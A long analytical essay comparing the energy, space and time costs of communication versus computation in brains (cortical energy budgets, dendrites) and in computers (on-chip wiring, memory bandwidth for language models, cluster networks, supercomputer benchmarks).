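None of these budgets was meant to separate communication from computation. Levy and Calvert started with a definition of computation and sorted the brain's energy use to fit it. They treat each neuron as a device that estimates a hidden quantity from its inputs and encodes the estimate in the time between spikes. *Brain power*, the commentary published with their paper, illustrates the distinction with vision. The optic nerve carries an image from the eye to the brain without changing it, which is communication. A cell in the visual cortex computes when it combines many inputs to signal that a horizontal bar is present.

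On this definition, one computation uses the ATP that a neuron needs to pump out the ions its excitatory synapses let in between two of its spikes. Levy and Calvert put this at about 0.1 watts for the whole human cortex. They put communication at about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, which covers maintaining the resting charge of axons, firing spikes and recycling transmitter packets. A separate 27% of the cortex's energy goes to growing new synapses and to the membrane and internal transport they require.

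If computation and communication make up the other 73%, the cortex uses about 4.9 watts in total. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) derives a similar figure, 4.4 watts, from glucose measurements, so the overall scale looks sound. It also gives 9.6 watts for the whole brain. The familiar figure of 20 watts counts all the energy in the glucose supplied to the brain, much of which turns into heat before any cell can use it.

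The ratio of communication to computation is much less certain than the total, because the figure for computation is so small. A draft from the previous year, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at more than 20 times as much. Most of the change from 20 to 35 came from lowering the computation estimate by a tenth of a watt, about 2% of what the cortex uses.

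Levy and Calvert tested their division of energy use by calculating how many successful synaptic inputs a neuron should receive for each spike it sends to get the most information per joule. The answer was about 2,000, close to their estimate from anatomical and physiological data, and they had to include both kinds of energy use to get it. The match makes the division more than arbitrary labeling, but one matching number can't rule out other divisions. Their neuron uses about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit it computes.

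The commentary welcomes the result but calls for research into what counts as computation and what limits follow from computing with living cells. It also shows that computation and communication are hard to separate. When it describes the method, it counts excitatory currents as energy used for computation. A few sentences later, it cites Attwell and Laughlin's finding that spikes and their effects on receiving neurons dominate the brain's energy use, and it classes both as communication, even though the effects on receiving neurons are largely the same excitatory currents.

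### One budget, several answers

The share of signalling energy that the rat cortex uses for communication depends on what counts as communication. By Howarth and colleagues' figures, spikes alone use 21%. Including the release and recycling of transmitter raises the share to 30%, and including the resting charge raises it to 50%. If the currents at receiving synapses also count, as the last stage of delivering a message, the share is 100%.

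Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) classed the current's journey from the synapse to the start of the axon as communication, and counted only the final summation that decides whether the neuron fires as computation. By that definition, communication uses 99.998% of the energy. Levy and Calvert later counted the excitatory currents as computation, which lowered communication's share to 97%.

Other researchers estimate energy use per synapse. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) concludes that synapses use most of the energy in the cortex, often close to 90% or more. It gives a figure of between 160,000 and 280,000 molecules of ATP per second for each synapse in the primate cortex. This is the energy use of the whole tissue divided by the density of synapses, so it includes the energy used by nearby axons, dendrites and glial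 cells. Dividing Lennie's totals for the human cortex in the same way gives about 170,000. The 90% estimate comes from a separate argument based on how energy use and synapse density rise and fall together as the brain develops. Even a reliable share for synapses would not separate communication from computation, because a synapse is where one neuron's message ends and another's calculation begins.

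Classification explains only part of the gap. Under Levy and Calvert's rules, communication would account for at most half of the rat's signalling energy in Howarth and colleagues' budget, far below 97%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how often neurons fire. At Lennie's low human firing rate, the currents at receiving synapses use about a quarter of a watt across the whole cortex, not far from Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts or the 0.2 in their draft. When neurons fire rarely, computation as Levy and Calvert define it uses little energy because little of it happens at any moment, while the axons need energy all the time.

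AI Impacts' estimate of at least 10% and Levy and Calvert's 97% are shares of different totals, so they don't directly contradict each other. Levy and Calvert's total leaves out cell upkeep, the growth of synapses and every part of the brain except the cortex. Their 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is about 36% of the 9.6 watts that the whole brain uses, before adding any communication outside the cortex. That is more than three times AI Impacts' 10%, which AI Impacts meant only as a minimum.

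### Do dendrites only carry signals?

Many dendrites change their inputs on the way to the cell body, so treating them only as wire leaves out part of what they do. When enough neighbouring synapses on one branch are active together, the branch can respond much more strongly than the sum of their separate effects. Each branch can therefore act as a small detector of its own.

Suppose a neuron should fire when inputs A and B are both active, or when C and D are both active, but not for any other pair. A neuron that only adds up weighted inputs cannot do this. A and B together must reach the firing threshold, as must C and D, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But A and C together must stay below it, as must B and D, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold. A neuron with A and B on one dendritic branch and C and D on another can do it if each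 branch responds only when both its inputs are active. Neurons that only add could do the same job with at least one more cell, such as one that detects A and B together, but that cell would have to send its result along its own axon, a message the branched neuron doesn't need.

Wu and colleagues study this effect in artificial networks whose units have similar branches. In their paper and an earlier version of it, *Mitigating Communication Costs in Neural Networks* (2023), they propose that such branches could substantially reduce the energy that artificial networks spend on communication, because each unit computes more before it sends anything. If real dendrites work the same way, some of the tissue that looks like wiring exists to reduce the need for wiring. But a result about artificial networks cannot show how much of a real dendrite's volume or energy goes towards computing.

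Most of the human brain by volume is communication even if dendrites and synapses count entirely as processors, although the objection does rule out the claim that the brain is more than 95% wire. Dendrites and their spines fill about half of human gray matter by Karbowski's figures, and all of that might count as machinery for computing. But the earlier estimate of two thirds for axons alone barely changes, ranging from 60 to 73% as white matter's share goes from 40 to 60%.

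Energy is harder to divide, and the objection weakens Levy and Calvert's estimate less than one might expect, because they already count the excitatory currents in dendrites as computation. A rough calculation from Lennie's dimensions gives dendrites a larger share. Axons have about 77% of the combined surface of axons and dendrites. If every part of the surface leaks equally, keeping axons charged takes about 21% of the energy of human gray matter, and keeping dendrites charged takes about 7%. Adding the energy for spikes and transmitter brings the axons' share to about 27%, and adding synaptic currents brings the dendrites' share to about 15%. Axons then use nearly twice as much energy as dendrites, far less than 35 times as much. More than half of the energy goes to glia and to upkeep that belongs to neither axons nor dendrites. The assumption about leakage could easily be wrong, and the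 calculation leaves out white matter, which would increase the axons' share.

The evidence from brains supports the claim about space well, but it supports the claim about energy only with qualifications. Axons probably use more energy than the parts of the brain that compute, but the factor could be anywhere from two to 35, and their share of all the energy the brain uses is probably nearer a third than nine tenths. Of the other two costs, only time applies to a brain. Wen and Chklovskii give a plausible reason why delay shaped the brain's layout, but they do not estimate how long neurons spend waiting for one another. Engineers can measure how long a processor stops when it runs out of data, but it isn't obvious what waiting would mean for a cell with thousands of inputs, some of which are nearly always active.

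## Moving data within a chip and to its memory

To change the signal on a wire, a chip has to charge or discharge the whole wire. At the same voltage, a wire twice as long holds twice as much charge and takes twice as much energy. The wires inside an adder are microscopic, so carrying two numbers to it can easily use more energy than adding them.

Dally and Vishkin's *On the Model of Computation* (2022) contains two opposing essays on how programmers should measure the resources a calculation uses. In the first, Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts the energy of adding two 32-bit numbers at 0.02 picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Moving them one millimetre takes 1.9 pJ, 95 times as much. Moving them about a hundredth of a millimetre therefore takes as much energy as adding them.

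Dally's figure works out to 0.03 pJ per bit per millimetre, and other estimates are higher. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares brains with chips, derives about 0.1 pJ from basic physics for fairly reliable signalling at one volt. *RPU* (2026), a chip design for running language models, assumes 0.2 pJ for the wiring inside memory chips. According to *Brain Efficiency*, newer manufacturing processes lower the energy per millimetre only slightly.

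Most of the energy of reading a memory also goes into its wires. Dally puts the energy of reading 64 bits at 0.64 pJ for an 8-kilobyte block and 58 pJ for a 256-megabyte memory on the same chip. All but 0.6 pJ of the larger figure is used to carry the address and the data 15 millimetres each way. In *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016) use the rule of thumb that the energy grows with the square root of the capacity, because a memory with four times the capacity is twice as wide. The rule is rough, since it predicts that Dally's larger memory needs about 180 times the energy of the smaller one, while his figures give 91 times.

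Where a program keeps its data therefore greatly affects how much energy it uses. Dally imagines 16 chips with 256 processors each, adding up one long table of numbers. If each processor adds the numbers in its own memory and passes on only the total, the job uses 1/354 of the energy it would with the data placed at random. (Later in the essay he gives the ratio as 230.) He wants programmers to account for the distance data travels in every memory operation. Vishkin accepts this for specialised routines and chips, but argues that parallel machines are already so hard to program that a further burden would drive programmers away.

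### Where the 64,000-fold ratio comes from

The ratio that Wu and colleagues cite comes from the same essay by Dally, who gives 0.02 pJ for adding two numbers and 1,300 pJ for fetching them from main memory. He doesn't say which generation of chip either figure describes, and they probably describe different generations.

The ratio of 64,000 seems to combine the energy of an addition on a recent chip with a memory figure from 2014 or earlier. Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a table from Horowitz's *Computing’s Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014) for the 45-nanometre generation of chips (a smaller number means a newer process). In that table, reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 pJ. Two such reads take 1,280 pJ, which is exactly 64,000 times Dally's 0.02 pJ for an addition. But the table gives 0.1 pJ for the addition.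 *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 0.03 pJ for the same addition in the 7-nanometre generation, so Dally's 0.02 pJ must be for a chip at least that recent.

For ordinary memory this makes little difference, because *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* still gives about 1,300 pJ for a 64-bit read. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor, and the same paper gives 250 to 450 pJ for it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents Horowitz's older range of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ as the cost in "modern process technologies".

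*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of NVIDIA's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU, using component figures from published measurements. The table compares the three sets of figures in picojoules. All except the arithmetic figures are scaled to 64 bits.

| Operation | Horowitz (45 nm) | Dally and Vishkin (generation not given) | Karfakis and colleagues (A100, 7 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
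| One arithmetic operation | 0.1 (32-bit addition) | 0.02 (32-bit addition) | 0.70 (16-bit matrix operation) |
| Moving data 1 mm | not given | 1.9 | not given |
| Reading a small on-chip memory | 10 | 0.64 | 102 |
| Reading a large on-chip memory | not given | 58 | 301 |
| Reading main memory | 1,280 | 1,300 | 839 |

The A100's figures for on-chip movement and main memory are both much higher than Dally's because they include the overheads of a working chip. Of the 839 pJ for main memory, the HBM itself uses only 294, and moving the data across the GPU uses the rest.

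On an A100, fetching two 32-bit numbers takes about 28,000 times as much energy as adding them. But a language model mostly multiplies and adds 16-bit numbers. Fetching one of those takes 210 pJ, as much as 300 matrix operations, so 300 is the ratio that applies to a GPU running AI. Dally estimates that in an ordinary processor, handling the instruction raises the energy of an addition to 80 pJ, so a memory fetch takes only 15 times as much.

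When moving data takes much more energy than computing, it can save energy to calculate a result twice instead of storing it. Training reuses the intermediate results of each layer, which the chip can either store or recompute. In Dally's example, writing a 16-bit result to main memory and reading it back takes 640 pJ, while recomputing it takes 0.16 pJ for each input to the layer. Recomputing therefore uses less energy only in layers with fewer than 4,000 inputs, and large language models often have wider layers than that. When Karfakis and colleagues simulated the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s, doubling the memory capacity cut energy use by 28%, partly because the GPUs no longer had to recompute results they had no room to store.

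### The roofline model

Fetching data takes time as well as energy. The roofline model gives the highest speed a processor can reach, in operations per second (FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers):

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity})$$

If a job does few operations per byte, the rate at which memory supplies data limits its speed, and the processor sits idle part of the time. As the number of operations per byte (the arithmetic intensity) rises, the speed rises in proportion until it reaches the processor's peak. A graph of speed against arithmetic intensity therefore slopes up and then flattens, like the outline of a roof.

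NVIDIA's H100, a GPU two generations older than Vera Rubin, has a peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.4 TB/s, according to Dally. It can therefore do about 294 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Memory bandwidth limits its speed in any job that does fewer operations per byte than that.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, which the GPU multiplies by square tables of parameters. Suppose a table is n numbers wide and the GPU handles B tokens together. The multiplication takes 2Bn² operations. The GPU has to read the table and the B lists and write B new lists, which makes n² + 2Bn numbers of two bytes each. The arithmetic intensity is

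$$\frac{2Bn^2}{2(n^2 + 2Bn)} = \frac{1}{1/B + 2/n}$$

With a table 4,096 numbers wide, the H100 can reach these speeds:

| Tokens handled together | Operations per byte | Attainable speed, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 54 | 5% |
| 128 | 120 | 410 | 41% |
| 350 | 299 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 1,638 | 1,000 | 100% |

The last row represents a large training batch. The arithmetic takes 0.27 milliseconds and moving the data takes 0.05, so the memory easily keeps up. The first row represents writing text for a single user. The model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so it has to read every parameter again for each token. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Reading the user's prompt is more like training, because all its tokens are available at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for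 Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the reading phase as often limited by arithmetic and the writing phase as limited by memory.

For a single user, the top speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model, so more arithmetic capacity can't raise it. A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so an H100 can generate at most about 210 tokens per second. Vera Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would raise the limit to 1,200.

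### Serving many users at once

Once the GPU has read a parameter, it can use it for many users. With 16 users, it produces nearly 16 times as much text as it would for one, and each user waits hardly any longer. According to the table, total output keeps rising until about 350 people are using the model at once.

In practice the limit comes sooner. Users share the parameters, but each conversation has its own record of the text so far, the key-value cache, which the model rereads for every token. Dally's H100 has 94 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up 16, which leaves 78 for the caches, or about 220 megabytes for each of 350 users. If the caches fill that space, every step reads all 94 gigabytes, which takes 28 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 36 tokens per second, and the GPU runs at roughly a fifth of its peak (ignoring the arithmetic on the caches). It still produces about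 60 times as many tokens per second in total as it would with one user.

Energy follows a similar pattern. On the A100, reading a parameter takes 210 pJ and the two operations that use it take 1.4 pJ. The GPU would have to serve about 150 users at once before the arithmetic used as much energy as the reading. With the training batch in the table, main memory accounts for only about 8% of the combined energy of main memory and arithmetic.

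But energy adds up even where waiting times overlap. Karfakis and colleagues found that A100 runs taking almost the same time differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6. One reason is that the GPU's matrix units work on blocks of fixed width and fill any empty space with zeros. For small batches, this raised the number of operations to as much as 64 times the useful number. The extra operations didn't slow the GPU, which was waiting for memory anyway, but they and the on-chip traffic they caused accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idling.

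Someone who runs a large model at home for one person therefore gets far less out of the hardware than a company with thousands of customers. A single user can narrow the gap by having the model work on many separate tasks at once.

### Bandwidth has lagged arithmetic

Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold (about 55% a year), while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold (about 33% a year). The less precise arithmetic used in AI has sped up far more. Dally shows a 1,000-fold gain in a little over ten years, most of it from shorter numbers and from instructions that do many operations at once. Shorter numbers also take up less bandwidth, so the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened by less than the ratio of 1,000 to 17. If the numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8, it widened about 15-fold.

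Geometry explains part of the lag. *Brain Efficiency* points out that when transistors shrink enough for four times as many to fit on a chip, the number of wires leaving the chip at best doubles, because those wires have to cross its boundary.

Bandwidth has grown faster in recent years. Going from 3.4 TB/s on the H100 to 19.2 on Vera Rubin, four years later, is a 5.6-fold increase, or 54% a year. Ma and Patterson still expect the gap to widen. They also report that HBM became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while the cost of ordinary memory roughly halved from 2022 to 2025. (In 2026 a surge in demand pushed up the price of all memory.)

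Faster arithmetic can save more energy than higher bandwidth, even when generating text. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 144 A100s serving DeepSeek-V3 with a guaranteed minimum speed for each user. Doubling the bandwidth cut energy use by 26%, but doubling the arithmetic speed cut it by 31%, because the GPUs could then serve larger batches without falling below the minimum.

### What the remedies give up

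HBM is the standard remedy. Manufacturers stack up to 16 memory chips and place the stack next to the processor, with as many as 2,048 data connections in the newest version. The stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor, which limits how many it can have. Karfakis and colleagues compared three kinds of memory at the same bandwidth:

| Memory | Capacity | Energy per bit, including on-chip overhead |
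|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the processor | 40 GB | 13.1 pJ |
| GDDR7 on the circuit board | 128 GB | 18.5 pJ |
| LPDDR5X behind a link and switch | 640 GB | 24.0 pJ |

HBM thus saves energy but has less capacity, which limits batch size. In simulations of a 235-billion-parameter model, HBM gave 12 to 15% more text per joule than GDDR7 when each user received more than 20 tokens per second, because batches were small at that speed. *RPU* proposes giving up more capacity to save more energy, with a stack that holds only 768 megabytes. By its estimate, this stack would use 1.45 pJ per bit, compared with 3.44 for a recent HBM stack, but would cost 81% more per gigabyte.

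Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of flash memory could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM, with the same bandwidth. But flash wears out with repeated writing, and each read takes microseconds to begin, so it suits a finished model's parameters much better than its caches. Putting processors directly under the memory would shorten the wires and cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two or three, but the heat would be harder to remove.

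Another approach keeps all the data on the processor chip. By Dally's figures, reading the large on-chip memory takes less than a twentieth of the energy of reading main memory. But this memory takes up about 100 square millimetres for every 256 megabytes, so a 400-square-millimetre chip could hold only about a gigabyte even if it contained nothing else. *LLMET* (2026), a study of on-chip memory for language models, describes the wiring overhead of conventional on-chip memory as prohibitive at gigabyte scale.

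Wafer-sized chips avoid the size limit. Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then cut it up. The company Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece, so signals between its regions can stay on the silicon. The largest square that fits on such a wafer is about 210 millimetres wide. At Dally's density, that square would hold about 113 gigabytes if it were filled entirely with memory, leaving no room for processors. DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter, would need six such squares. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras and Groq, a company that makes ordinary-sized chips on the same principle, and that both had to add external memory.

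Sending 64 bits across 210 millimetres of a wafer takes about 400 pJ at Dally's rate, more than the 320 pJ he gives for sending data off a chip. A wafer-sized chip therefore saves energy only when most signals travel a short distance, as in the grid that Hillis designed.

Software can reduce the traffic too. Wu and colleagues found that image-recognition networks with branched units did about as well as standard networks with the same number of parameters but four times as many units. Having fewer units could save a lot in the training example above, where inputs and outputs make up 80% of the data moved. It would probably save little for a single user, because nearly all the traffic then consists of parameters, and their number doesn't change.

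### Memory traffic and network traffic

An H100 generating text for one user is idle more than 99% of the time, even though it sends nothing to another machine. A faster network would not reduce that idle time, and faster memory would not shorten the wait for a message from a machine 1,000 kilometres away. Arguments about interconnect often treat memory delays and network delays as the same problem. Jung's *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (2025) groups small memories, slow access to memory and traffic between GPUs together as a "communication tax". It cites industry analyses that put communication at 35 to 70% of training time, but that range covers only the traffic between GPUs. The range also deserves some caution because Jung's employer, Panmnesia, sells technology for linking memory and processors.

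Karfakis and colleagues put the energy needed to send data between two A100s in the same server at 64 pJ per byte, less than the 105 pJ per byte an A100 needs to read its own memory. However, GPUs can read their own memory many times faster than they can exchange data.

For an AI spread across the internet, total memory bandwidth grows with the number of machines. A thousand identical computers have a thousand times the memory bandwidth of one, however far apart they are. If each holds a complete copy of the model, it can read the parameters from its own memory at full speed and send only the results over the network. If the model is too large for any one machine, the machines have to exchange data for every token. Ma and Patterson note that these messages are frequent and often small, so network latency matters more than network bandwidth.

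## What the network of a large computer costs

Memory bandwidth grows automatically as a computer gains processors, but network bandwidth depends on how many switches and cables the builder buys and how they are arranged. The usual measure is bisection bandwidth, the smallest total bandwidth between any two equal halves of the machine. A network with more bisection bandwidth is more expensive and uses more electricity, but it reduces the time processors spend waiting.

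### Fat trees, dragonflies and tori

A fat tree arranges switches in tiers. Processors plug into the bottom tier, and each switch below the top has as much bandwidth going up as going down, so any half of the processors can send to the other half at full speed. The example below connects 16 processors using switches with four ports each.

1. Each bottom switch uses two ports for processors and two for cables to the middle tier. That takes 8 switches and 16 cables to the processors.
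2. The 16 cables going up from the bottom tier need 8 middle switches, which send another 16 cables to the top.
3. Top switches have nothing above them, so all four ports face down, and 4 switches are enough.

The total is 20 switches and 48 cables. The bandwidth between the two halves of the machine equals that of eight cables, one for each processor in a half.

For switches with k ports arranged in L tiers, the largest possible fat tree has

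$$N = 2\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{L}\ \text{processors},\qquad L\,N\ \text{cables},\qquad \frac{(2L-1)N}{k}\ \text{switches}$$

With 64-port switches, this gives:

| Tiers | Largest number of processors | Cables per processor | Switches per 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 3 | 78 |
| 4 | 2,097,152 | 4 | 109 |

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives the same limit of 65,536 GPUs for three tiers of NVIDIA's 64-port InfiniBand switches. InfiniBand is a type of network common in supercomputers. Three tiers of 128-port Ethernet switches can connect 100,000 GPUs. Adding a fourth tier would require a third more transceivers, the devices at each end of an optical cable that turn electrical signals into light and back.

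The number of cables per processor rises slowly as a machine grows, but the extra cables are the long ones. Copper cable is the cheapest and works up to about 3 metres. The cheaper optical transceivers reach about 50 metres, those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances cost more than 10 times as much. Longer wires therefore make larger machines more expensive, and larger brains also use more resources for their longer wires.

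A torus connects processors directly to each other, without separate switches. In its three-dimensional form, each processor has cables to its six neighbours in a grid, and the grid's opposite faces are also connected. A dragonfly is the grouped design described earlier for 100,000 units, with switches as the units and often several cables between each pair of groups.

The next table compares the three layouts for 65,536 processors. The torus measures 64 by 32 by 32. The dragonfly has 128 groups of 32 switches, with 16 processors on each switch and four cables between every pair of groups.

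| Layout | Switches | Cables | Cables across the narrowest cut | Longest direct route, in cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tree | 5,120 | 196,608 | 32,768 | 6 |
| Dragonfly | 4,096 | 161,536 | 16,384 | 5 |
| Torus | none | 196,608 | 2,048 | 64 |

One in 6 of the fat tree's cables crosses the cut, compared with one in 10 for the dragonfly and one in 96 for the torus. The fat tree has 6.4 cables across the cut per switch, and the dragonfly has 4. But cables differ in price, and the torus can use short ones throughout. Only about 32,500 of the dragonfly's cables run between groups. The dragonfly's weakness is that the 512 processors in one group share four direct cables to any other group, so heavy traffic between two groups has to detour through other groups.

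Under Rent's rule, the fat tree has an exponent of 1 and the torus 2/3. A torus therefore suits programs that send most data to nearby processors, as in the grid that Hillis designed, and a fat tree suits programs that may send data to any processor.

According to Patel and Nishball, nobody builds a large AI cluster with a full fat tree. Companies build islands with full bandwidth inside and less between them. Meta had a design for up to 32,000 GPUs in which the network was seven times slower between its eight islands than within them. A similar design for 98,304 H100s has four islands. Each GPU can send 50 gigabytes a second within its island, but only about 7 if every GPU sends to another island at once. This design needs about 3.14 cables per GPU, compared with 4 for a full fat tree, and the cables it eliminates are the longest ones.

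The compromise works because programmers keep the exchanges that carry the most data inside a server and send only those that carry the least between islands. One large firm saves more money by linking its islands over the ordinary Ethernet network that loads data and connects buildings. Patel and Nishball warn that growing models could add so much traffic to this second network that it costs as much as the main one.

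### The share of the price

Estimates of the network's share of an AI computer's price range from under 5% to about 20%, and they count different things.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated that the network between servers made up 9 to 13% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Links inside a server were counted as part of the server. Staff pay made up 29 to 49% of the total, and without it the network's share is a little under a fifth.

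The share is much lower in Google's TPU v4, a system of 4,096 of the company's own AI chips. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that the optical switches and other optical parts account for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. These figures leave out the electrical links within each group of 64 chips and the circuits on the chips that drive them. TPU v4's network is also a torus, and a torus with 16 processors along each side has only a quarter of a fat tree's bisection bandwidth. Google's figures therefore show that a network can be cheap if the software suits it, but not how much a network costs if it can carry traffic equally well in any direction.

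The most recent figures are NVIDIA's sales for the quarter to April 2026, which were $60.4 billion for data-centre computing and $14.8 billion for networking (NVIDIA, 2026). The table also includes two earlier quarters, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts $46 billion revenue in another record quarter* and Anews' *Nvidia posts strong Q3 on ‘off the charts’ AI chip demand* (2025), and two more calculated from the growth rates that NVIDIA gave.

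| Quarter ending | Computing, $ billion | Networking, $ billion | Networking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (derived) | 34.1 | 5.0 | 13% |
| July 2025 | 33.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| October 2025 | 43.0 | 8.2 | 16% |
| January 2026 (derived) | 51.2 | 11.0 | 18% |
| April 2026 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 20% |

NVIDIA has since switched to dividing its data-centre revenue by type of customer. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2026 Earnings* attributes the growth in networking to Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs. The networking figure therefore probably includes at least some of the equipment inside racks. NVIDIA presumably counts the link circuits on the GPU itself as computing.

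These are NVIDIA's revenues, which can differ from its customers' total spending. Many customers buy GPUs from NVIDIA but avoid its markup on networking by using switches built around Broadcom chips, with transceivers from other makers. NVIDIA's revenues exclude this spending on the network. But they also exclude what customers pay other companies for buildings, power equipment and storage, which would lower the network's share of total spending.

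Networking accounts for less than half of the money spent on a large computer. A builder who spent about 50 cents on networking for each dollar of computing, twice NVIDIA's ratio, would still spend only a third of the combined total on networking. Communication could be most of the expense only under a much broader definition that also counts fast memory and the wiring inside chips.

The network's share of a computer's cost can also be low because the builders chose to buy less bandwidth. An owner who accepts a sevenfold drop in bandwidth between islands gets a cheaper network, but programmers have to work around the drop. The 20% share therefore reflects the cost of a network that meets the needs of current training methods, and a program with less orderly traffic might need a much more expensive one.

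### The share of the electricity

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Patel and Nishball. Each GPU draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server, including power supplies, ordinary processors and network cards, adds about 575 watts per GPU. Equipment outside the servers, such as storage, switches and transceivers, accounts for roughly another 10%.

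Counting switches gives a separate estimate. One 64-port InfiniBand switch draws 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 with optical transceivers. The design with four islands, which has three full tiers and a much smaller fourth, needs about 8,100 switches for its 98,304 GPUs. At 1,500 watts each, they draw 12.2 megawatts, or 8% of the total power. A full four-tier tree for 100,000 GPUs would draw about 16.4 megawatts, or 11%. Since the 10% also has to include storage and other servers, even 8% may be slightly high.

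Network cards add to this. The card in the first version of NVIDIA's Ethernet system drew 50 watts more than the standard one, which comes to 5 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. The network as a whole therefore probably uses about a tenth of the electricity, or slightly more, depending on the equipment.

Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. Patel and Nishball put the cluster's annual electricity bill at $124 million and the price of its servers at more than $4 billion, so 8% of the electricity costs about $10 million a year. The bigger drawback is that the network uses power that could run more GPUs. When Patel and Nishball were writing, no single data-centre building had 150 megawatts to spare. Each GPU, with its share of everything else, needs 1.5 kilowatts, so the 12.2 megawatts that go to switches could run another 8,100 GPUs.

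The network's tenth of the computer's power is a small part of the energy used to move data. As the A100 figures showed, a GPU writing text for one user uses far more energy to read parameters from memory than to do arithmetic. That energy doesn't count as network power, because the data moves only within the GPU and between it and the memory beside it. The claim that communication dominates a computer's energy use is mostly about data moving a few centimetres or less.

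### Time lost on LINPACK, HPCG and training

Twice a year, the TOP500 project ranks supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large set of equations in which every unknown can affect every other. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, so processors reuse each number many times. A second benchmark, HPCG, solves the kind of equations used to simulate heat or fluids, where each unknown depends only on its neighbours. It does very little arithmetic with each number, so it moves far more data per operation than LINPACK.

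The table gives scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), published in June, in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second).

| Machine | Network | LINPACK | HPCG | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | LingQi | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | Slingshot-11 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | Tofu D | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Frontier (US) | Slingshot-11 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
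| Aurora (US) | Slingshot-11 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| LUMI (Finland) | Slingshot-11 | 380 | 4.6 | 1.2% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | InfiniBand | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

The ten fastest machines were unchanged in the November 2026 list. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports one notable newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, which reached 343 petaflops on LINPACK and 4.3 on HPCG, or 1.3% of its LINPACK speed.

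The HPCG benchmark mainly tests memory, so a machine that loses 99% of its speed on it is weaker evidence for the claim about communication than it seems. Fugaku reaches 3.0% of its theoretical peak in the HPCG project's ranking. It has 158,976 processors, each able to read its memory at about 1 TB/s. The main step in HPCG needs roughly 12 bytes for every two operations, so memory speed alone would limit Fugaku to about 27 petaflops, or 5% of peak, even if its network were infinitely fast. Its actual score is 16 petaflops, so the network and every other source of delay together account for at most about two fifths of the running time.

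The other machines support this reading. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and LUMI all use the same generation of network, yet the share in the last column varies twofold between them. CHIE-4 does well because it uses NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip with very fast memory and modest speed in the 64-bit arithmetic that LINPACK requires. Its low LINPACK score flatters the ratio. (Graph 500, a benchmark that follows links through a huge graph, tests the network more directly.)

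AI training is much closer to LINPACK than to HPCG. Patel and Nishball report that training runs for models with a trillion parameters used up to 40% of the peak speed of H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and up to 35% in 8-bit. The other 60 to 65% is lost to the network, power limits, inefficient code, recomputed results and slow machines that hold up the others. A run at 40% of peak can spend at most 60% of its time waiting for the network, and the other losses make the true share lower. The top of the 35 to 70% range that Jung cites is therefore possible for such a run only if some of the communication happens while the processors are computing.

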